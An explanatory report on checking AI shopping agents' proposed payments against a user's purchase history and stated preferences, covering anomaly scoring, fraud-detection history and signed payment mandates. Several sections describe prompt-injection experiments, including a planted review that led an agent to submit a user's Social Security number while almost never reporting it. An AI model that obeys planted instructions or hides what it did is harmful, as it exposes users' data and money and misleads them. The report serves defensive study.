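# Checking an AI agent's transactions against the user's past behaviour and stated preferences

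## The check, the threats it is meant for, and a worked case

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, and some agents can now shop and pay. For example, Amazon's assistant Rufus can track a price and complete the purchase once the price reaches a set level, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* An agent could spend money on something the user never wanted, and many people seem aware of this risk. In Visa's Trust Index of September 2026, 72% of US consumers said they had used an AI assistant, but only 23% would trust one with their payments, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents*.

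One defence is a consistency check, which compares each purchase with the user's past behaviour, stated preferences, or both before it goes through. Purchases that do not fit are stopped or flagged. The idea comes from card-fraud detection, which looks for spending out of line with a customer's usual pattern.

### From request to payment

Kankaala's *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* describes an agent's software as a loop. A program prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and repeats until it reaches the user's goal. In shopping, the loop has four stages. First, the user makes a request. The agent then browses, which involves searching and reading listings and reviews, and may include exchanging messages with sellers. Next, it settles on a proposed transaction, which names an item, a seller and a price. Finally, it executes the transaction by paying.

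In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market whose agents follow nearly the same sequence. A customer's agent searches for businesses and sends them messages. A business's agent replies with an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that cites the proposal.

The consistency check should run after the agent proposes a transaction, because until then there is nothing definite to compare. It should finish before the transaction executes, so that the user does not have to seek a refund. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) places a verifier at this point, as a gateway between the user's agent and the merchant, though it enforces mandates (digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay) and does not look at habits. A signature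 alone is not enough protection, because malicious product text can still reach the model's reasoning; *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) concludes that payment security "cannot be reduced to signing a mandate". The check should also run outside the agent, since an attacker who controls the agent would otherwise control the check.

The check takes three inputs:

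- the proposed transaction: amount, seller, goods and time;
- the profile, a statistical summary of the user's past transactions;
- the user's stated preferences, which include one-off requests and standing instructions (rules for future purchases, such as a price limit).

The check can approve the transaction, ask the user, or refuse. It asks or refuses after raising a flag, which signals that something needs attention. The check does not replace passwords or card security. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), which proposes a similar check, assumes that ordinary authentication and access controls stay in place underneath it.

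### Four threats

An attacker can hijack an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, message or record that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Kankaala, who heads threat intelligence at the security company F-Secure, tested this with a shopping agent and a mock marketplace she had built. She told the agent to buy a spring coat and planted a product review that mentioned a discount code on an outside website. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent went to that site and submitted the user's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and it almost never reported having done so. Kankaala had made the agent easy to fool by using a cheaper, older model and loose instructions, but crude commands such as "ignore previous instructions" still did not seem to work. The successful text looked like a normal step in getting a good price. The harm in her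 test was a data leak and not a payment, so a check on transactions would have had nothing to examine.

In impersonation, someone else poses as the user's agent or takes over the account that sends the agent its orders, without tampering with the agent's reasoning. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, gives the examples of a hacked shopping account and a cloned phone that sends orders by text. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports that human shoppers give off identity signals as they browse but agents do not always supply equivalents, so retailers find it harder to establish who is operating an account and whether the customer approved the purchase. For a consistency check, this threat resembles a stolen card, because the spending follows the thief's wishes and may depart from the owner's habits.

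Agents can make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. CBS News reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder in San Francisco, asked an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. In November 2026, Visa published a benchmark that tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks (Visa, 2026). In each task, the model had to find out the customer's needs through conversation and buy nothing if no product met them. The models failed 42.8% of runs. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the best model passed 82.2% of attempts and the worst 28.9%, with Gemini and Muse agents scoring highest. The Paypers adds that 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. That figure overstates how often the models bought the wrong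 product, because Visa also failed a model that bought before uncovering all the customer's requirements.

Fraud is harder to catch when the user has been deceived, because the agent is doing what its user told it to do. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes a network of fraudulent websites, each with a conversational AI agent that kept victims engaged for days or weeks and could talk them out of contacting their bank. If such a victim tells a shopping agent to pay the scammer, the payment matches the stated preference, so only the comparison with past behaviour might flag it.

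Some attacks are hard to assign to one of these categories. A counterfeit shop with very low prices may contain no planted instruction. An agent that buys from it has believed a false listing, which is an honest agent's error even though a criminal set up the shop.

### What happened in a simulated market

Bansal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Arizona State University, measured both manipulation and plain bad shopping. They filled their market with synthetic customers and businesses, restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, the smaller 33 and 99. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The team scored a purchase by its utility to the customer:

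$$U = V \times F - P$$

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is the value of having the need met, which the team fixed at twice the average price of the desired items. If an agent buys the wrong meal, F is 0 and the customer loses the whole price.

The researchers tested manipulation by adding deceptive text to some businesses' descriptions: false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and basic and strong prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, with manipulating businesses typically receiving under 1.0 of a possible 3.0 payments, though the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often redirected all payments from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the manipulating business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also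 paid more to businesses with fake credentials or fake popularity. Qwen3-14B completed too few payments to show much about its susceptibility.

Models that resisted attacks were not necessarily careful shoppers. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced total customer utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary for general readers, concludes that agents should assist human decision-making, not replace it.

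The market was artificial and its agents did not learn from earlier trades, so the percentages do not apply to real shops, though the same kind of harm might occur there. A hijacked agent in this study bought an ordinary meal from the wrong restaurant, and neither the type of goods nor the kind of seller would have looked odd in the customer's records.

### Where current models stand

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of their successors resist injection much better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Against two less capable variants of GPT-5.6, they succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. The figures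 originally come from Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Much depends on the safeguards around the model. Attackers hijacked the browser agent built on the previous version, Opus 4.8, about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. VentureBeat also compared the companies' safety documents and found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, which limits comparison across the industry.

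Low failure rates against familiar attacks may also make a model look safer than it is. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues generated about 30,000 odd bargaining ploys from Wikipedia articles and used them on agents that were selling coffee beans. GPT-5 never took a loss in 1,000 rounds without the ploys, but with them it accepted a deal worse than walking away in 0.5% of interactions, or one in 200. The rate was 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B.

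The most recent test suggests that false bargains are now a bigger problem than hidden commands. In November 2026 Slobodan Manic, of the publication No Hacks, sent nine models on 6,156 simulated shopping trips, described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. One listing on every shelf carried a hidden instruction for AI systems to choose it, which worked 14 times, always on the same small Gemini model. On about half the trips the shelf also held an obviously fake deal, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of normal. The models bought it on 37% of those trips. Claude Opus never did, in 360 trips, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it on 16%, GPT-6.1 Sol on 22% and Claude Haiku on 60%. The Opus and Haiku models were the 5.5 versions, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные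 скидки в 37% случаев* (2026).

The user's wording also mattered. Models bought the fake 19% of the time when the user stated no preference and 53% of the time when the user asked for the best value. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models had a tool for asking the user questions, but in those 315 cases they used it only ten times, always about slipper sizes. Manic tested models without the extra protections that finished shopping apps may add, and every shop was invented. Still, a separate check that can ask the user a question would add a step these models almost never took themselves.

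*Agent Bazaar* (2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers. When one deceiver controlled three of the sellers, buyers running on frontier models sent under 5% of revenue to the deceptive listings. When the deceiver controlled nine, the share rose to between 10% and 17%. The sellers' reputation scores were a clear warning, but the buyers did not use them consistently.

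### Counting the check's mistakes

A consistency check can fail in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it flags a transaction the user wanted, and it misses an attack when it approves a fraudulent or hijacked one. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 proposed transactions.

| | Fraudulent or hijacked | Wanted by the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 48 (false alarms) | 64 |
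| Approved | 4 (missed attacks) | 932 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all transactions that are fraudulent or hijacked, is 2% (20 in 1,000). Precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent or hijacked, is 25% (16 in 64). The other 75% of flags (48 of 64) are false alarms. That figure is easy to confuse with the share of wanted purchases that the check flags, which is only 4.9% (48 of 980). If the base rate were lower, the same check would have lower precision.

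The definitions fit two of the four threats well, but they fit an honest agent's mistakes and deceived users less well. A flag on an honest agent's mistake is not a false alarm, because the user did not want the purchase, but it does not count towards precision either, because nobody committed fraud. A deceived user wanted the payment when they requested it, so whether a flag on it counts as a false alarm depends on when someone asks the user if they wanted it.

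### Ana's three cases

Ana is an invented user with an agent that can pay by card. Last year she made 200 card purchases, with a median of €48. The natural logarithms of the amounts had a standard deviation of 0.7, and since e^0.7 is about 2, one standard deviation corresponds to doubling or halving the amount. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of her purchases fell between €24 and €97. Fourteen purchases (7%) came from sellers new to her, and two (1%) took place between midnight and 5 a.m. Her one standing instruction to the agent is to restock household goods, spending up to €80 an order, and to ask before using a new seller.

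In Case A, an attacker has hijacked the agent, which proposes buying €340 of gift cards from a new seller at 3 a.m. The purchase is unusually large and late for Ana. It also breaks every part of her instruction, since gift cards are not household goods, €340 is over the limit, and the agent has not asked her about the seller.

In Case B, the agent is working properly. At the same hour, it proposes a €340 suitcase, also from a new seller. Ana asked yesterday for a suitcase costing up to €350. The amount, the hour and the newness of the seller are the same as in Case A, so a profile built on those three features cannot tell the two purchases apart. Yesterday's request does distinguish them, but Ana never said whether it overrides her rule about new sellers.

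In Case C, an attacker has again hijacked the agent, which proposes €62 of overpriced household goods on Ana's usual marketplace. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, lists overcharging among the things a malicious merchant may do, along with swapping items and influencing the agent's record of what the user authorised. The order is close to Ana's median and under her €80 limit, and she approves of both the goods and the marketplace. Her card history doesn't reveal the overcharging because it records totals, not item prices.

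## Scoring a purchase against the user's past behaviour

A consistency check compares Ana's next purchase with her 200 past ones. It builds a profile from the history, then calculates a deviation score, which measures how unusual a proposed transaction is given that profile. This takes four steps: choose the features to compare, summarise the history of each, measure how far the new purchase departs from it, and combine the measurements.

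### From 200 purchases to one number

The usual features are the amount, the seller, the category of goods, the time, the place and the time since the last purchase. A feature helps only if the records contain it and thieves' purchases tend to differ from the owner's in that respect.

Amounts need rescaling first, because most people make many small purchases and a few very large ones. An extra €300 is a big change for someone buying lunch and a small one for someone buying a car. Logarithms deal with this, since equal distances on a log scale stand for equal ratios. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, which describes a model trained on Visa's card data, put every numerical feature on a log scale for the same reason. The check can then give an amount x a robust z-score:

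$$z = \frac{\ln x - \operatorname{median}(\ln X)}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}}$$

X is the user's past amounts. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the past log amounts from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the logs follow a bell curve. Ana's denominator is 0.7, so a €340 purchase scores ln(340/48) / 0.7 ≈ 2.8, or 2.8 spreads above her €48 median on the log scale.

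The score is "robust" because one odd purchase barely moves a median. If a user with the same typical amounts as Ana but only 20 purchases then pays €5,000 for a holiday, the ordinary standard deviation of the logs jumps from 0.7 to 1.2. A z-score based on the mean and standard deviation would then be about 1.4 for a €340 purchase instead of 2.8, and the check might let the purchase through.

Sellers and categories have no natural scale, so the check counts how often each kind of event has happened. If p(e) is the share of past purchases with property e, the surprise of seeing it again is

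$$s(e) = -\ln p(e)$$

An event that always happens has a surprise of 0, and rarer events have more. The amount can go on the same scale by asking how often Ana would spend at least €340. If her log amounts follow a bell curve, the answer is 0.26% of the time. The check then adds up the surprises:

$$S = \sum_i s(e_i) = -\ln \prod_i p(e_i)$$

Cases A and B, the hijacked agent's gift cards and the suitcase Ana asked for, come out as follows.

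| Feature | Share of Ana's purchases | Surprise, Case A | Surprise, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €340 or more | 0.26% (from the bell curve) | 5.96 | 5.96 |
| Seller new to her | 7% (14 in 200) | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Midnight to 5 a.m. | 1% (2 in 200) | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Total | | 13.2 | 13.2 |

For comparison, a €48 daytime purchase from a familiar seller scores about 0.8, so the gift cards and the suitcase are both far outside Ana's normal range. Because they have the same score, the check must treat them the same way.

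The total also looks more precise than it is. Taken literally, 13.2 means a probability of about 1 in 550,000, or one such purchase every 2,800 years at Ana's rate of shopping, yet in Case B she requested it yesterday. Part of the problem is that there is little data. Two night purchases in 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the surprise for a night purchase could be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.7.

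The score also depends on where the boundaries of each event are set. If Ana had no purchases between 3 and 4 a.m., a check that used one-hour slots would assign infinite surprise to a purchase in that hour. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built by the financial company Revolut that avoids hard boundaries by placing the hours on a circle, so 11:55 p.m. counts as close to 12:05 a.m.

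### When features go together

Adding surprises amounts to multiplying probabilities, and that is correct only if the features are independent. For two events a and b, the true joint surprise is

$$-\ln P(a,b) = s(a) + s(b) - \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The last term is zero if the features are independent. But both of Ana's night purchases might have come from new sellers, perhaps because she browses unfamiliar shops when she can't sleep. In that case, 1% of her purchases are night purchases from new sellers, and the joint surprise is 4.6. The simple sum gives 7.3 because it counts the same habit twice. The correction lowers the total for Cases A and B from 13.2 to 10.6.

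A check that scores each field separately can also miss a strange purchase. A user may often spend €150 and often visit cafés, but a €150 café bill would still be strange. *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper from Visa Research, describes the basic fields of a transaction as highly correlated. When someone buys shoes, for example, the type of shop, its name, its location and the price all depend on one another.

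For numerical features, a standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlation. With two z-scores whose correlation is ρ, its square is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

A user's grocery bills might tend to be larger after a longer gap between purchases, with a correlation of ρ = 0.8. A bill 2 spreads above normal would then give D² = 4.4 after a gap 2 spreads longer than normal, but D² = 40 after a gap 2 spreads shorter than normal. If the check ignored the correlation, it would score both purchases at 8.

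Estimating how the features relate to each other takes more data than the simple sum. Six features have 15 pairwise correlations, and a table of every combination of seller, category and hour would leave most combinations with no purchases. With only one person's card history, a designer must either assume the features are independent, which is wrong, or estimate their relationships from very few examples.

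### Where the method came from

Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model protects computer accounts by keeping a profile of each user's past activity. The system matches each new log entry to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. One successor, SRI's NIDES, learned what was normal for each user and combined the deviations across all its measures into one statistic, much as the surprise sum does.

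Mobile-phone companies soon had a similar problem when criminals "cloned" phones by copying their identification codes, so that the criminals' calls appeared on the victims' bills. Fixed limits worked badly because a pattern of calls that suggested fraud on a prepaid phone could be normal for a business customer. Comparing each phone's calls with its own past calls avoided this problem.

Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, automated the comparison at the American phone company NYNEX. Their system first searched a large database of customers' calls for indicators of fraud. It then built monitors that profiled each customer's legitimate behaviour on those indicators. If night calls from a certain district were an indicator, a monitor would measure how often the customer normally made them. A final stage learned how to combine the monitors' outputs into an alarm. In their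 experiments on call records, the automatic method did better than hand-crafted ones and could adapt as conditions changed.

Richard Bolton and David Hand proposed two techniques for card accounts in 2001. Break-point analysis compares an account's latest run of transactions with the run before it and looks for a sudden change. Peer-group analysis finds accounts that have behaved alike and checks whether one of them has started to behave differently from the rest. Weston, Hand and colleagues, in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, contrast peer-group analysis with the usual practice of profiling each account alone. A peer group helps when everyone's behaviour changes at once. In December, for example, Ana's spending may differ from her own history but still match that of people who shop as she does.

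Card-fraud systems also came to rely on running counts and totals, such as the number of purchases in the past hour or the amount spent in the past week. Ana makes about four purchases a week, so five €60 purchases within an hour would be unusual for her, even though each would look ordinary on its own. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how early systems fed such hand-designed statistics into decision-tree models, and how later work trained neural networks on the transaction histories themselves.

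### Learning from confirmed fraud

A deviation score is unsupervised, so it needs no examples of fraud. *An Unsupervised Neural Network Approach to Profiling the Behaviour of Mobile Phone Users* used a neural network to spread a set of typical calls, or prototypes, across records from a UK phone network. A supervised method trains a classifier on past transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Hollmén used both approaches in a thesis on mobile-phone fraud, modelling fraudulent and normal calls in one and looking for abrupt changes from a usage profile in the other.

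Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, supplied a way to see what each method leaves out. They treated transactions as coming from two random processes, a normal one, N, and a misuse one, M. If N(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that each process produces a transaction with features x, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{misuse} \mid x)}{P(\text{normal} \mid x)} = \frac{M(x)}{N(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{misuse})}{P(\text{normal})}$$

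Ana's profile estimates only N(x). Her deviation score is high when N(x) is low, and treating a high score as a sign of fraud assumes that thieves are no less likely to make that purchase than other purchases. A classifier estimates the ratio. If past thieves bought gift cards far more often than suitcases, a classifier given the category of goods would rate Case A as riskier than Case B, even if Ana had never bought either. But that rating would be based on fraud against other people, and it would count against Ana if she bought gift cards for her family at Christmas.

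Helman and Liepins proved that the accuracy of any detector depends on how much the two processes differ, and this limit applies to both methods. Where the same features occur equally often in a thief's purchases and the owner's, the ratio is 1 and the features don't help distinguish them.

Classifiers learn from labels, which may be wrong, and they learn to recognise kinds of fraud that have already occurred. A new kind, such as fraud through a hijacked shopping agent, has few confirmed cases at first. Unsupervised scores can flag it from the first day if the purchases look unusual. A firm can also use both methods, as Fawcett and Provost did when they fed the outputs of their profiling monitors into a system trained to raise alarms.

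### Short histories

A new user's profile contains mostly gaps. If Ana had made only ten purchases, none of them at night, the simple formula would give a night purchase a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. The check can borrow from similar users instead:

$$\hat p = \frac{k + m\,p_0}{n + m}$$

Here the event has occurred in k of the user's n purchases, p₀ is its share among similar users, and the data from similar users counts as m purchases. Suppose 2% of similar users' purchases happen at night and m is 20. If Ana has made ten purchases, none at night, her estimate is 0.4/30, or 1.3%, and the surprise is 4.3. After 200 purchases, two of them at night, the estimate is 2.4/220, or 1.1%, and depends mostly on her own record.

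Borrowing works worst for people who differ from their group. A nurse on night shifts who makes five of her first ten purchases at night would get an estimated night-purchase rate of 18%, although her own rate is 50%. The surprise of another night purchase would then be 1.7 instead of 0.7. The gap shrinks as her history grows, but until then she may get more false alarms. Choosing more similar users, such as other night workers, would help, but a new user's first few purchases provide little information for choosing them.

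### Changing habits

People move house, have children and change jobs, so old purchases gradually become poor evidence. One common solution gives each purchase a weight that halves after a fixed time:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,I_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = 2^{-a_i/h}$$

The age of purchase i is aᵢ days, h is the half-life, and Iᵢ is 1 if the purchase had the property in question and 0 otherwise. With a half-life of 90 days, a year-old purchase has 6% of the weight of a new one.

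A short half-life reduces how much history the check can use. If Ana spread her 200 purchases evenly over the year, their weights would add up to about 67 with a 90-day half-life and about 24 with a 30-day one. An event that makes up 1% of her purchases would then have a total weight of less than one purchase, so the check would need to borrow from similar users again, with the weighted totals in place of k and n. Annual habits would also fade, since with a 90-day half-life, last December's presents would carry only about 6% of their original weight by next December. With a long half-life, the check would go on flagging Ana's 3 a.m. purchases for months if she started working nights. A short one would adapt sooner, but it would also come to accept a thief's purchases sooner if nobody reported them.

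Ostroukhov and colleagues faced the same trade-off with Revolut's data and trained on 25 months of events. They argue that older events may reflect patterns and products that no longer exist, which could make predictions worse. For the most active users, they keep only the latest 6,500 events. They also keep the dates of some milestones, such as the first time a user put money into the account, because the cutoff would otherwise hide the account's age.

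### Models trained on transaction sequences

Since 2025 several payment companies have published models that learn from long sequences of transactions. These are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Much of the mathematics is familiar from Ana's case. The model of Yeh and colleagues predicts the features of a card's next transaction. For the log amount y it gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and training penalises it by

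$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma + \frac{\ln 2\pi}{2}$$

The first term is half the square of a z-score. For a category such as the country, the penalty is the negative log of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, called the surprise. Unlike in a hand-built profile, μ, σ and the probabilities change with everything the cardholder has just done. If Ana booked a flight last week, the model could assign a higher probability to a suitcase purchase and score Case B lower than Case A. But the card records would still not include her request to the agent.

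Yeh and colleagues sampled about six billion Visa transactions by 30 million cardholders, with up to 512 transactions per card, which covers more than two years for most people. They trained a model on the first 24 months and tested it on the last. It predicted the next merchant correctly 14% of the time and the next merchant's category 43% of the time, so most purchases were hard to predict even with two years of history. The model detected abnormal behaviour 2.12 times as well as Visa's deployed system, though Visa does not disclose the measure. A version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour did 1.96 times as well as the deployed system, so most of the gain did not depend on learning to predict purchases. The comparison used stored data, and Visa was still working towards deployment.

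Visa's other model, *TransactionGPT*, added a sequence of transactions to about 400 features that Visa had already prepared for detecting anomalies. Versions that used the sequence without those features did 87% to 90% worse than the production system. A model that used only the features of a single transaction did 7.7% better than production. Adding the sequence in a straightforward way gave a 7.3% improvement over production, and only a more elaborate way of merging the two reached 22.5%. Each sequence had just eight transactions, so the results are weak evidence about long histories, but they suggest that raw purchase records are a poor substitute for well-chosen features.

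Ostroukhov and colleagues trained Revolut's model on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries, including payments, taps in the app and messages users received. They first trained it without fraud labels, by having it fill in hidden parts of each record, then adapted it to fraud detection and other tasks. Compared with Revolut's earlier fraud model, the largest version raised precision by 16.7% and recall, the share of all fraud that a system flags, by 64.7%. Both figures are relative, and Revolut has not published the absolute ones, so recall could have risen from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 82%.

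In Revolut's smallest model, adding account details such as the customer's plan and balance range to the event history raised fraud recall by 85.6% and precision by 46.8%. Long histories were less useful for subscriptions. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, points out that Revolut's model was only modestly better at predicting whether a subscription payment would repeat, and that making the model a hundred times larger hardly helped. It also lists similar sequence models from the bank Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace.

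The best evidence comes from a live test at Ant International, a payments group based in Singapore. The model, which Han and colleagues describe, uses the histories of the user, the card and the device, along with features of the current payment and links between users. From June to October 2026, the company randomly assigned 30% of its platform's transactions to this model or to one of two existing systems, a neural network and an older system built from decision trees. Each system could intervene in 0.5% of transactions.

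In the first eight weeks, the systems scored transactions but did not intervene. The 0.5% of transactions that the new model ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of those later confirmed as risky, compared with 7.4% for the decision trees and 16.5% for the neural network. From August to October, when the systems made real decisions, the share of money lost to chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 28% lower with the new model than with the decision trees, or 26% lower after adjusting for transaction dates. The paper's headline figure, a 37.9% cut in overall losses, appears to include the weeks when no system intervened, so the August-to-October result is safer to rely on.

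Sequences mattered more in Ant's tests on stored data than in Visa's. Removing them cut the share of fraud in the top 0.5% from 10.1% to 1.8%, while using sequences alone gave 4.3%. Ant's sequences covered devices as well as users and cards, which may explain part of the difference from *TransactionGPT*. Sequences can show, for example, that someone tried again after a rejection. In one cluster of histories, mostly from people evading the company's controls, 95.6% of the next attempts went to the same merchant, typically within five minutes. The typical wait outside that cluster was almost 23 hours. Scoring each purchase separately would miss this pattern unless the designer included the time gap and the earlier rejection in the score.

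The model also uses data from other users, as the formula for short histories does. Han and colleagues studied one group of merchants whose customers had 7.8 past events on average. When fraud labels were scarce, training first on another marketplace's longer histories (29.5 events on average) worked better than training first on the group's own. With more labels, the advantage disappeared and a mixture of both worked best.

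Such models can run fast enough to check a payment before it goes through. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process, from collecting the history to making a decision.

None of these four papers reports a test by anyone outside the companies involved. The data are private, and two of the companies withhold the absolute results. Han and colleagues write that they are committed to independent auditing, but the live figures are Ant's own measurements. They also tested on a public set of artificial card transactions from IBM. The riskiest 0.5% of transactions contained 83% of the fraud in that test, compared with 30% in Ant's live test, so a good score on public data may be a poor guide to how a system would perform with real customers.

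## Checking a purchase against instructions and stated preferences

The gift cards in Case A and the suitcase in Case B have the same deviation score based on Ana's card history, but yesterday's request and her standing instruction can distinguish them. The agent may also have kept remarks from earlier conversations. For example, she may have mentioned while planning a trip that she can't stand hard-shell cases.

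A check needs something definite to compare a purchase with, so someone has to turn each statement into a test.

| Source | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Current request: a suitcase for up to €350 | One suitcase, total at most €350 | Whether delivery counts towards the limit, and when the request lapses |
| Standing instruction: restock household goods for up to €80, ask before using a new seller | Goods on a list, total at most €80, seller in past orders | Whether a candle is a household good, and whether the seller rule covers other goods |
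| Remembered preference: dislikes hard-shell cases | Soft shell | Whether she still dislikes them, and how much |

Ordinary code can compare a total with €350 and get the same answer every time. Classifying a candle takes judgement, and a language model can do it with some errors. Checking a purchase against the remark about suitcases is harder still, because the agent must first find the remark and interpret it correctly. Even a correctly interpreted remark that the user likes a product doesn't give the agent permission to buy it.

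### Signing the user's limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's limits in signed mandates that other companies can check. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls this principle "verifiable intent, not inferred action". Google has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes mandates as a durable record of consent.

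A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which means it lists the user's limits, or closed, which means it authorises one final order. If Ana wants the agent to buy the suitcase while she is away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, sets out the following sequence:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates and repeats back to Ana what it is going to buy.
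2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows Ana the terms. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent finds a suitcase. The merchant signs the final checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
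5. The company that supplies the payment credential compares the payment mandate with Ana's payment limits. The merchant compares the hash with the checkout it issued and tests the order against her limits on the goods. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order.

If Ana is present, she approves the final order herself, so the open mandates are unnecessary. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, places the merchant's signed checkout inside the checkout mandate, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature. AP2 also restricts which of Ana's limits each company receives.

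These checks would stop Case A if Ana's €80 limit were in the payment mandate, because €340 exceeds it. The credential company would refuse the payment regardless of what the hijacked agent claimed.

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved certain terms. It doesn't show that those terms match what the user wants, because the agent wrote them and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out the user's wishes. If the agent misunderstood Ana and she approved the terms without reading them, the signature would be valid but the purchase would still be wrong. AP2 also allows companies to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential held by the user, and in that case the signature is only as reliable as the provider's own login.

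Some wishes are hard to express in a mandate. One of AP2's examples is an order for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can test the price, but "close" needs a definition, such as a list of seating blocks. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit if they specify the data format and how to evaluate it. Ana's rule about new sellers would need a list of the sellers she has used.

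A purchase can also satisfy every limit and still be bad. A hijacked agent with authority to spend €350 could buy a €60 suitcase for €349. The merchant tests the order against Ana's limits on the goods, so a dishonest merchant could skip that test. AP2 repeats the test if there is a dispute, but by then Ana has paid.

### Using a valid mandate twice

A mandate can also cause harm if someone reuses it or submits it to another merchant. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by four eBay employees, analyses this problem. Its verifier, described in section 1, sits between the agent and the merchant. Agents often retry failed requests and run several tasks at once, so a well-behaved agent might accidentally submit the same mandate twice. An attacker might copy a mandate from a debugging log and submit it to another merchant.

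The proposed verifier adds two tests to the usual checks of signature and expiry. The first ties the mandate to its context with a hash:

$$H = \text{SHA256}(\text{task} \parallel \text{agent} \parallel \text{merchant} \parallel \text{scope})$$

The verifier recomputes H from the incoming request and rejects the request if the result differs from the signed value. The other test uses a nonce, a number the verifier accepts only once. The verifier records each nonce as it arrives and rejects any repeat until the mandate expires.

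In a simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them with no false alarms. These results follow almost directly from the design, since the simpler verifier had no test that could detect a repeat. The more useful finding is that both new tests were needed, because the nonce stopped only repeats and the context hash stopped only redirection to another merchant.

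The extra checks add little delay and take up little space. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* reports that, at 10,000 requests a second, the average delay was about 3.8 milliseconds, mostly from verifying signatures, and the list of used nonces took up about 12 megabytes. Real deployments would have some false alarms that the simulation did not, for example when a fresh mandate looks expired because two computers' clocks disagree.

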